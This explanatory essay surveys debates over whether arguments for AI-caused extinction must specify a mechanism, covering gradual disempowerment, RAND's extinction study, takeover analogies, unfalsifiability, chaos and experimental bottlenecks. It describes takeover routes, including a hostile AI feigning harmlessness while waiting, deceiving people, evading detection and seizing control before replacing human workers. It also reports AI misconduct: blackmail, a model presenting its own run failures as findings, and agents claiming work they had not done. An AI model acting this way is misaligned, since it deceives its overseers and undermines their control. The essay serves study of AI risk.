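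*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a mechanism that doesn't even require an attacker. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. About 60 percent of US GDP pays for labour, which gives workers money to spend and businesses a reason to make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and ran the security forces, governments and businesses would have much less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in states that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

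Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI profits and shared out the money, this would only shift the problem, because people would come to depend on the government for their income just as it stopped needing their taxes.

No AI system in this account is trying to win, so the reasoning about the bus doesn't obviously apply. But if people would lose control to AI systems that never tried to take it, a hostile AI could get the same result by acting like the harmless ones and waiting.

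The account still needs a social mechanism, which experts can also dispute. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down, such as organised opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape both policy and public opinion. A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted its scenarios and empirical claims to be more concrete, which would make this political claim easier to check.

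History gives some support to both sides. British monarchs lost almost all their power and kept their palaces, which resembles gradual disempowerment, but only after their opponents had executed one king and driven another abroad. Those kings fought back and still lost. Jedlička argues mainly that conflict could send events in many directions, which doesn't guarantee that people would win. This is a better reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth than to doubt that people could lose control. If people kept control of their institutions, Kulveit and colleagues could no longer claim that disaster needs no hostile AI, but arguments about hostile AI would be unaffected.

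### Extinction or loss of control

A minimum example of how AI could take control doesn't also show how it could cause extinction, just as showing that a burglar could get into the garden doesn't show that he could open the safe.

Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology to argue that everyone could die. Most examples that use existing means stop at loss of control. Karnofsky's argument holds even if the AI systems only contain people, since he counts that as defeat. Christiano's slower scenario ends with today's human values as a minor force in a civilization that spreads through the stars. His faster one involves obvious destruction and no chance to correct course, but he doesn't say that everyone dies.

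Kulveit and colleagues go further and write that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction". They distinguish relative disempowerment, where people may stay well off but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs. Extinction would require something like absolute disempowerment, which is harder to establish. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of income fell to 1 percent, their total income would be the same as it is now.

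But the supply of land wouldn't grow a hundredfold, so competition for land from AI systems could make food unaffordable even for people whose incomes hadn't fallen. Even then, humans would go extinct only if no government, charity or AI system spent even a tiny part of an enormous economy on keeping some people alive, and no community could feed itself. People could lose their influence without any of this happening, so anyone who argues that the loss would lead to extinction has to explain what would happen to people once they could no longer stop the AI systems, and why none of them would survive.

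## The view that a claim of extinction must say how it would happen

A species can be far more capable than another and want to wipe it out, but still fail. People are far more intelligent than rats and have spent centuries trying to get rid of them. They have cleared rats from some islands but never from a continent, because rats live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and can recover from a few survivors.

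Like rats, humans are widespread and adaptable, and some critics conclude that anyone who claims AI could cause human extinction must describe how. The example of rats doesn't establish this, since people have driven hundreds of other species extinct, mostly without meaning to, by destroying habitats or introducing predators. But whether a species dies out depends on how it lives as well as on what threatens it, and many of those species lived in one small area or depended on one kind of habitat.

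Extinction is therefore a claim about where people are and what they need to stay alive. An AI that defeated every army would still have left people alive on remote islands, so an argument that ends with military defeat doesn't establish extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki wouldn't count humanity as extinct yet even if the survivors could no longer have children, and they would want an argument that no remaining technology could help.

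Intelligence also needs a way to act on the physical world. Nintil's 2022 essay *Set Sail For Fail?* gives the example of a very capable AI running in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle, where it could do nothing of interest. The same AI would be much more dangerous in a society where strangers can rent computing power and people deal with each other through screens.

Naming the steps lets people check them. An electrical engineer can't assess the claim that "humanity would lose", but can say whether a data centre would keep running after power station staff stopped coming to work. Specific stories also show where defences could go. In Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story, the AI begins thinking in a language that its makers can't read well, and Kraus points out that more careful researchers would take this as a warning. Kraus also finds it implausible that nobody would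 suspect an autonomous AI of starting a plague that lasts for years, as the story requires. He could make these criticisms only because Yudkowsky and Soares gave details.

Nintil complains that people worried about AI have written a lot about when it will arrive and why it is hard to control, but little about how it would win. One suspected cause is Vingean uncertainty, since anyone who is sure that an AI will find a way has little reason to look for one. Nintil thinks this reasoning goes too far. Someone in the 10th century couldn't have foreseen the air conditioner without the physics behind it, but people today roughly know the laws of nature and could draw up a fairly complete list of what an AI might try. That seems too optimistic, since chess players know all the rules and computers still surprise them.

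Someone can ask for a mechanism and still take the risk seriously. Nintil does, and finds plenty of danger even after assuming there will be no advanced nanotechnology, self-improving AI or superhuman persuasion. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by contrast, calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because of the physical limits such a system would have to overcome. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out.

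### The RAND study

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon made the most direct attempt to apply the test in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report published in May 2025. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill everyone with any tools it might have. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that if they could disprove the hypothesis, AI might pose a real extinction risk.

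One workable scenario would refute a hypothesis like this, but no number of failed scenarios can prove it. If a homeowner says a house is burglar-proof, three failed break-ins make the claim more believable, but a fourth could still succeed and refute it.

The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which people commonly see as existential risks. It counted the AI as successful only if every human died, so the collapse of civilization wasn't enough.

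RAND's researchers rejected nuclear war as a route to extinction. In passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they report considering various ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons and finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". The war would be a cataclysm, but some people would survive and might rebuild.

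They were less certain about pathogens and couldn't determine whether these present a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer's article goes a little further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. He thinks the main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves.

They concluded that ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people would move to wherever they could still live. But they called a deliberate attempt to make the planet uninhabitable "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", and added that it was unclear how AI might help bring it about.

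The team tested whether any scenario would hold up, and found one that might refute their hypothesis and another they couldn't rule out. According to the subtitle of Vermeer's article, a little maths shows extinction "wouldn't be that easy". That is a fair description of the findings, but extinction could be very hard to cause and still be possible, and Vermeer himself says it isn't absurd to think AI could kill everyone.

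The team also identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

They concluded that an AI without all four would fail, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

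This list holds up better than the three verdicts against the objection that AI would use some other means. If the people who maintain power stations die, whatever the cause, the electricity stops and so do the computers. The need for human maintainers is therefore an obstacle for every method, although it would shrink if robots became good enough to do the maintenance.

The first item is more doubtful. The team found that extinction wouldn't be plausible in any of their three cases unless someone deliberately sought it. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to kill people as a side effect of pursuing other aims. In their story, the AI covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. It could do this without intending to kill anyone, and living far apart wouldn't save people if it used the whole planet. An AI may never be able to build on that scale, but a study of three other cases can't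 show that extinction always requires intent.

Each verdict also covers only one scenario, and rejecting every scenario separately doesn't rule out extinction from a combination of them. The RAND report acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and adds that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### Killing everyone or taking control

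The Existential Risk Observatory replied the following month that a future AI need not be limited to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It argued that the RAND team, by choosing three fields, had tried to predict what something much smarter than themselves would do.

This is a good reason not to generalise from three verdicts to AI as a whole. But it doesn't show that a fourth means exists, and a sceptic can reasonably ask for an example. The Observatory's main answer is that killing everyone is the wrong test, because those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that won control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

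Rotterdam is a more complicated example than this suggests. German troops had been fighting their way across the country for four days, so the Dutch surrendered to an army as well as to the bombers. The occupiers then relied on Dutch officials, police and railway workers to keep the country running. The occupation ended after five years because countries that Germany hadn't conquered fought back. An AI that controlled only part of the world would face the same problem, but if it controlled all of it, nobody outside would be left to fight back.

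An AI that already controlled a working society could also keep people running the power stations while it built machines to replace them. It would have years to become independent of human maintainers, instead of having to do so during a collapse it had caused. It might not need to hide, either. Two of the four requirements on RAND's list are therefore much easier to meet after a takeover than during a sudden attack.

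This reply doesn't refute the RAND team's evidence that killing everyone quickly would be very hard. The Observatory is right that a slower route through loss of control could avoid some of the hardest parts. But the claim that an AI would take control needs as much explanation as the claim that it would kill everyone, including how it would take control and why people couldn't take it back. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate the media or pay people, but concedes that this is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it.

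### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds tools to automate work, and they acknowledge at the start of their essay that critics think the company's work will destroy the world. They have a commercial interest in the book being wrong, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but not to reject them.

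They agree that demanding an existing hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they want a theory that also predicts something about today's systems. They argue that a theory about how AI systems acquire their goals is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from today's systems. They list cases such as a model resorting to blackmail and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler", and say we would expect such behaviour if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are all too human. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss good behaviour as the result of companies training chatbots to seem friendly. They write that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe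 this without specific evidence.

Probability theory has a rule that helps here. If seeing something would make a person more confident in a theory, then failing to see it should make them less confident. Suppose the alien-drives theory gives a 90 percent chance that some chatbots would have behaved bizarrely by now, and the rival theory gives a 60 percent chance. Both figures are invented. Someone who started out thinking the two theories equally likely, and then saw bizarre behaviour, should give the alien-drives theory a probability of

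$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6.$$

If every chatbot had behaved well, the probability should instead have been

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.2.$$

With these figures, the bad behaviour is weak evidence for the theory, but its absence would have been strong evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares can count the cases on their list as support only if they would have become less confident had those cases not occurred.

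S.K., who answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph on LessWrong, defends the book on several of these points. S.K. argues that it isn't very reassuring that people rarely catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, because no existing model could survive on its own or take over the world. S.K. also thinks some chatbots' fixation on spirals is hard to explain as a human drive. S.K. adds that even if AI systems did have human drives, humans have committed genocide.

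Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objected to the demand for empirical evidence. They argued that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, so people have to reason about it before they can observe it. One commenter, who found the book's version of the argument fairly weak, wished the Mechanize founders had answered the best version instead. Another replied that critics can hardly be blamed for responding to the book, since it is supposed to be its authors' most up-to-date case.

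Most of this exchange is about motives, so it belongs to the conflict step. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another response on the forum, describes the Mechanize founders as expecting safety research to work rather than considering it unnecessary.

One part of the exchange does concern the means of harm. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Harms, say humanity will get only one try at giving the right aims to an AI that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues, like Collier, see a long range between powerless AI and AI that could do this. They place Microsoft in the middle of that range, because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily take over the world. If AI systems spend years in that range, people will see which ways of gaining power work for those systems and can respond. S.K. answers with the AI 2027 forecast, a detailed scenario in which a company improves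 its AI in stages and doesn't notice that one generation has gone wrong until the next turns against the company. The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence that this would happen, but it does show that gradual progress helps only if people can see what is going wrong.

Whether a forecast can be tested also depends on the rival forecast it is compared with. Two surveyors might agree that the sea is wearing away a cliff by a metre a year, but one expects the house at the top to collapse when the edge reaches it, and the other thinks the foundations go deep enough to hold. Measuring the cliff every year could refute a neighbour who thought it was stable, but it wouldn't show which surveyor is right about the house. To find that out before the edge arrives, they would have to dig down and inspect the foundations.

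Forecasts about AI work in a similar way. Rapid progress is evidence against the view that powerful AI is impossible, but not against the view that it will be safe. Any difficulty in testing the pessimists' forecast against the optimists' applies equally to both. The two sides need to find a disagreement they can examine now. A specific step in how extinction would happen, such as an AI keeping its computers running without human help, gives them one.

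A forecast that nobody can yet test might still be true, so unfalsifiability is a better objection to confidence than to the claim itself. Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, which is as much a problem for someone sure the odds are tiny as for someone sure they are high.

### Models too simple to show the risk

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) raise the possibility that nobody can meet the demand for a rigorous argument, whether or not the danger is real.

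"Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It proposes an extreme version of the law, that virtually any goal, pursued far enough, would result in human extinction. The paper takes no position on whether this is true, and examines what a model would have to include to test an argument for it.

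To explain the method, they imagine that Alice has built a rocket and pointed it at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can leave out a great deal and still help settle this, but it has to include the Moon's motion. In a model where the Moon stands still, the rocket will hit, but that result is no evidence against Bob.

They examine this argument about AI. People can't fully specify what they value. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources, and people need those surroundings to live. Restrictions on what the AI may do won't hold if it is powerful enough.

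To test this argument, a model must allow for human extinction and include an AI that can dismantle almost anything. The AI must also have some way around restrictions, such as acting through others, copying itself or doing something its designers didn't foresee. The model can't simply have the AI choose between actions labelled "help" and "harm", because the difficulty of defining harm is part of the argument.

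Most familiar test environments fail at least one of these conditions. In a boat-racing game, an AI can crash the boat, but there is no humanity to lose. An online meeting space is full of objects that nobody can take apart. The real world meets all of the conditions, but even an outstanding team of experts could not work out the best strategy in it and prove that it was the best.

Each condition makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated to analyse. Experiments might require building increasingly powerful AI, which would create the danger they were meant to measure. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk.

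They also give a reason to doubt Nintil's hope for a fairly complete list of what an AI might do. People don't know all the consequences of even the physical laws they know. One of their examples is using Wi-Fi signals to see through walls, which relies on physics that scientists understood long before Wi-Fi existed.

If this argument is right, people would struggle to build a simple, rigorous model of extinction by AI whether or not the danger is real. The lack of such a model is then only weak evidence against the danger, and it isn't evidence for it. The argument should therefore make both sides less certain, and it doesn't support a probability close to 100 percent.

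Kovarik and colleagues' argument also has limits. It assumes an AI capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may never exist. They discuss formal models of the whole case for extinction risk, so they haven't shown that it is pointless to study a single step, such as the survival of scattered communities, which the RAND team examined. Kovarik and colleagues themselves hope that researchers can split the question into independent parts simple enough to study.

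*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) looks for indicators of risk that can be measured without first choosing a scenario. Its co-authors include Alvin Moon, who worked on the RAND extinction study. The paper derives three indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Ecologists can sometimes tell that an invasive species is spreading dangerously before they know which native species it will displace. Similar warnings might be possible for AI, but only if AI systems behave enough like the populations in the models.

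### Evidence at each step, without a single story

In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki still demand evidence but don't require one detailed scenario. They set out a chain of events that could take many forms. An AI-related hazard has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, and attempts to stop them fail. A civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and the survivors can't preserve or rebuild what they need. The result is extinction or another permanent loss. They write that "each arrow", meaning each link in the chain, "requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument."

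The chain is only an illustration. Some steps might happen together, and a route might begin partway along. Permanent disempowerment has a separate chain, in which people hand over authority until they have no realistic way to get it back. Sienicki and Sienicki also don't require the AI to be conscious, to be hostile or to intend harm, so their account covers routes that RAND's first requirement would exclude.

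They keep the two kinds of route apart when they turn to probabilities. Let $C$ be an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and let $Q$ be the probability that humanity avoids every permanent loss if $C$ happens. Then

$$P(\text{permanent loss}) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(\text{permanent loss without } C).$$

They offer no estimates, but invented figures show why the second term matters. Suppose $C$ has a probability of 10 percent, $Q$ is 95 percent, and the chance of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe is 2 percent. The total is

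$$0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.025,$$

or 2.5 percent. Now suppose that new evidence about how well people survive and rebuild after disasters raises $Q$ to 99 percent. The first term falls by four fifths, but the total only falls to 2.1 percent. Evidence that people are hard to kill does little to reassure someone who is mainly worried about losing control without a catastrophe. It matters much more to someone who is worried only about literal extinction, since most of the second term might then drop out.

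Asking for evidence at every step can also mislead, because dividing the route into more steps can make any outcome look improbable. Six steps with a 70 percent chance each give a combined chance of about 12 percent. Splitting each step in two and assigning 70 percent to each half lowers that to about 1 percent, although nothing about the world has changed. To avoid this, people have to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, as Carlsmith does. If an AI's effects had spread around the world despite everyone's efforts to stop them, the AI would probably be very capable, or the defences very weak, so the chance of the next step should be higher.

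People who make mechanism-agnostic arguments could meet much of this standard without naming a weapon. They could look for evidence that AI systems can run for long periods without human maintenance, or that institutions fail to switch off systems they depend on. Either finding would support a step that many routes to extinction share, and experts could dispute it without guessing which route an AI would take.

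## Whether greater intelligence can overcome physical limits and slow experiments

No amount of intelligence would let a forecaster say whether it will rain in Leeds a month from today. People who disagree about whether arguments for AI risk need specific mechanisms often disagree first about how many other problems intelligence can't solve. Those who think a large capability advantage decides the outcome expect extra intelligence to keep helping, as it does in chess. Many who ask how an AI would win suspect that it would run into limits that thinking can't remove, or would have to wait for experiments.

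### Skill ceilings

A skill ceiling is the best performance that any intelligence could achieve at a task. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by the research group AI Impacts, calls the distance between human ability and this ceiling "headroom" and compares three games. Tic-tac-toe has almost no headroom, and chess has plenty. In pinball the ceiling is low even for a superintelligence because the ball's motion is chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in where the ball starts soon makes a large difference to where it goes.

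AI Impacts works out how low the ceiling is for a simplified table. It has no slope or friction, only three round disks with a radius of 2 centimetres, spaced 5 centimetres apart, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. Imagine two balls heading for a disk on parallel paths, a hair's breadth apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions, so the gap between them widens all the way to the next disk. If $R$ is the radius of the disks and $L$ is the distance between them, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least

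$$\frac{2L}{R} = \frac{2 \times 5}{2} = 5.$$

Now suppose the gap starts at $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown to

$$10^{-10} \times 5^{12} \approx 0.024 \text{ metres},$$

or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses completely. Nobody can do better by placing the ball even more precisely, because quantum mechanics would then make its speed less certain. No player of any intelligence can plan more than about 12 bounces ahead.

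More precise equipment helps only a little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. If she became a million times more precise, which is about as far as physics allows, she could predict about 12. A superintelligence could beat her at this game, but not by as much as a chess program beats an amateur.

Chaos rules out some stories about AI. AI Impacts mocks one in which an imprisoned AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling deadly factories. No mind could plan this, because some step would be too chaotic to predict. But AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries depend on such a story.

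The human brain also seems to be partly chaotic, over periods of less than a second, so an AI might be unable to simulate a particular person accurately enough to find the exact words that would persuade them. It could still learn what usually persuades people, as salespeople do.

### Strategy over many years

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply similar reasoning to companies and countries. They argue that raw intelligence gives less of an advantage the further ahead someone has to plan, because events that involve many people soon become too unpredictable for elaborate strategies. An engineer can test a bridge design before construction, but a company may need ten years to find out whether its ten-year strategy was any good.

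Barak and Edelman draw their evidence from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent.

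These scores may also arise because companies accept less intelligent chief executives who have more charisma, as AI Impacts points out. Similarly, height may hardly predict scoring among professional basketball players, even though being tall helps, because the shorter players got in by being exceptionally good at something else. The Swedish data also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

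Barak and Edelman's second argument doesn't depend on the Swedish data. Humans facing a hostile AI would have AI tools of their own. These tools could write code, design equipment or look for security flaws, and people can assess that work without trusting an AI's long-term plans. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second firm would have an insurmountable advantage. A hostile AI would have to be more powerful than future humans with these tools, which is harder than being more powerful than humans are now.

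A reader replied that an AI needs only one brilliant plan to work, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none would. Another objected to their treating science as short-term work, noting that one mathematician's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture succeeded only when another completed the proof. Their essay dates from the time of GPT-3, a language model that could do little by itself, but researchers now leave AI agents to work on a single project for days.

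AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman are probably wrong to conclude that AI would have almost no advantage over humans in long-term strategy. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence helps somewhat even where there is chaos. Barak and Edelman's argument is a reason to expect AI's advantage to be smaller in long-term strategy than in chess, but it doesn't show that the advantage is close to zero.

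A gap in skill may not decide a single contest. According to *Playing in the dark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a strong poker professional's edge over a competent player is about 5 percent of the money wagered, and luck outweighs skill over fewer than about a hundred thousand hands. The post compares humanity going through the arrival of powerful AI to playing a single hand. An AI that had one chance to take over would face the same problem, since even a far better player often loses a single hand. But the AI might be able to wait for better odds before acting.

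### Avoiding the unpredictable parts

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though nobody can predict the ball's path through a dozen bounces. AI Impacts explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They get high scores by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table.

An AI could choose its plans in the same way. It could also correct its course, which would reduce the need for long forecasts. A cyclist can't predict the gusts of wind on her way to work, but she can still get there by steering against each one. AI Impacts makes this point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds if they adjust what they do every day.

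AI systems have recently become good at *Slay the Spire*, a game of luck and planning in which players build a deck of cards and can't know which ones will turn up next. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty. Despite the luck involved, a good player can win with many different hands. But the game has fixed rules, and losing has no real consequences.

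In a real conflict, the other side can make itself harder to predict. AI Impacts notes that some pinball ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and guesses that designers do this to restore the chaos. Defenders could similarly inspect data centres at random times. An AI that had to deceive many people for years would also have fewer predictable routes to choose from than one that could finish quickly. How quickly an AI could finish depends partly on experiments.

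### Fewer experiments, or faster ones

Experiments, by contrast, are slow because it takes time to find the relevant facts, even if someone who already knew them could predict the result perfectly.

Say a research project needs $W$ years of human thinking and $r$ rounds of experiments, each of which lasts $t$ years and can't start until the previous round is over. For an AI that thinks $s$ times as fast as a human, the project takes

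$$T = \frac{W}{s} + r\,t.$$

A hypothetical research project takes a human team 10 years: four years of thinking and 12 rounds of experiments that last six months each. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in a day and a half, but the experiments would still take six years. To finish much sooner, it would need fewer or shorter rounds.

A puzzle shows how greater intelligence might reduce the number of experiments needed. One of 27 coins is slightly heavier than the rest, and the only tool is a balance scale. Someone who compares the coins two at a time may need 13 weighings. A cleverer person weighs nine against nine to find which nine include the heavy one, then three against three, then one against one, and finishes in three weighings. With 13 scales, even the first person could finish in a single round, so both intelligence and equipment can save time. But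 with one scale, even a genius can't be sure of finding the coin in two weighings. Each weighing has three possible results, so two weighings have only nine possible combinations of results, too few to pick out one coin from 27.

Experimenters can sometimes shorten each round too. A company that wants to know whether its paint will last ten years outdoors can put it under powerful lamps for a few months. It still has to check that the lamps damage paint the same way sunlight does, which requires someone to have done the slow test at least once. Computer simulations, similarly, are reliable only where people already understand the process well.

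Running many experiments at once takes laboratories, materials and people, which a hostile AI might not be able to get without attracting attention. It also works best when the attempts differ. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of work on groups of AI agents, cites tests in which a team of agents did worse than its strongest member, and others in which agents investigated a less varied set of questions than human researchers do. Copies with the same blind spot might all miss the same answer. However, those tests used older models and give no reason to think the problem is permanent.

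The number of rounds of slow experiments a technology needs depends on the technology, so we can't determine it from a general claim about superintelligence. This number is central to the dispute over nanotechnology.

### From "superintelligence" to bottlenecks

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a way to study such questions. It complained that people have rarely worked out how hard particular technologies are to develop. Its procedure has three steps:

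1. Pick a specific technology and define it concretely.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what a future technology could do before anyone can build it. Epoch AI knows of only one person, Damon Binder, who has publicly done this with explicit assumptions about AI. He designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

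Suppose the system doubled every four weeks, a figure invented for illustration. After 40 weeks it would be about a thousand times as large. Someone who finds this absurd can say which assumption they doubt. Perhaps robot labour wouldn't be abundant, because robots take longer to build than solar panels. In that case robots are the bottleneck, and the next question is how quickly robot factories could multiply. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would grow the system even faster would need to explain how. It might design a panel that takes less energy to make, but it couldn't increase the sun's output.

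If an argument for AI risk names a specific physical mechanism, people who disagree about whether superintelligence is nearly all-powerful can debate a narrower question, such as how long it takes to build a robot. An engineer can help answer that question.

Epoch AI responds to the objection that nobody knows how to model a superintelligence by modeling something weaker, such as a billion AI systems that each match the top human experts at virtually all mental work. If these systems could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This applies the logic of the minimum example to time. If the expert-level systems would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but the failure would show what the smarter ones have to do better, which might be designing more informative experiments or building equipment faster.

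Exploratory engineering has sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder rockets couldn't, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples from the successes.

Today's bottlenecks may not last. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of medicine in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They complain that people often stop there instead of asking whether testing could go faster. For AI risk, the cause of a delay also matters, because a hostile AI could ignore a delay that exists only because of a rule but not one that comes from chemistry.

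### What AI systems could do in 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. No human could have checked that draft, but the proof was also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to seldon.report's *28 November 2026* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT and a team led by Michael Rubinstein at Waterloo each rebuilt a condensed version of 76,000 lines and confirmed it.

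The proof shows that it was possible to be much better at mathematics than the best humans. Mathematics is also the kind of work in which intelligence should help most, because an attempt takes only computing time and the checker quickly finds any false step. In the formula above, $t$ is close to zero.

AI systems did much worse at open-ended research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

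*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A researcher who makes this kind of mistake learns less from each experiment and needs more rounds of them, however fast it thinks.

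Agents showed similar weaknesses in other tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of credit for each question. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half of the credit, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports on 135 papers that agents wrote to follow up the work of scientists at US national laboratories. None met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agents hadn't done or numbers that contradicted the agents' own records.

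Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Part of the reason may be how developers train AI. Barak and Edelman note that if an AI gets a reward only at the end of a long task, and each step might lead to a dead end, successes become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. With a 10 percent chance of a dead end at every step, only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent, of 50-step attempts would succeed, so the AI would have few successes to learn from.

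AI agents can still fail at tasks whose results are easy to check. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Improvement was easy to measure, but the best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the published technique's gain. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models.

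These results are a good reason not to assume that an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can also run a laboratory. They are much weaker evidence of a skill ceiling. People can do the tasks the models failed, so any ceiling must be higher than the models' performance. Ignoring a budget and misreading a faulty experiment are failures of judgment, and a more capable system might not make them. Some of the evidence is also quickly going out of date. Kirgis and colleagues mainly tested Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have surpassed. The best score on Epoch AI's tasks rose from 65 percent in October to 82 percent in November, if the two rounds are comparable.

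### What would settle the matter

None of these tests measures how far greater intelligence can replace slow experiments. A better test would give human and AI researchers the same equipment and the same unsolved problem, such as finding a longer-lasting battery material, and count the rounds of experiments each side needs. If the AI researchers needed fewer rounds with each new generation of models, slow experiments would be a weaker obstacle than sceptics think. If the number levelled off while the models kept getting better at everything else, that would suggest a limit that more intelligence doesn't remove.

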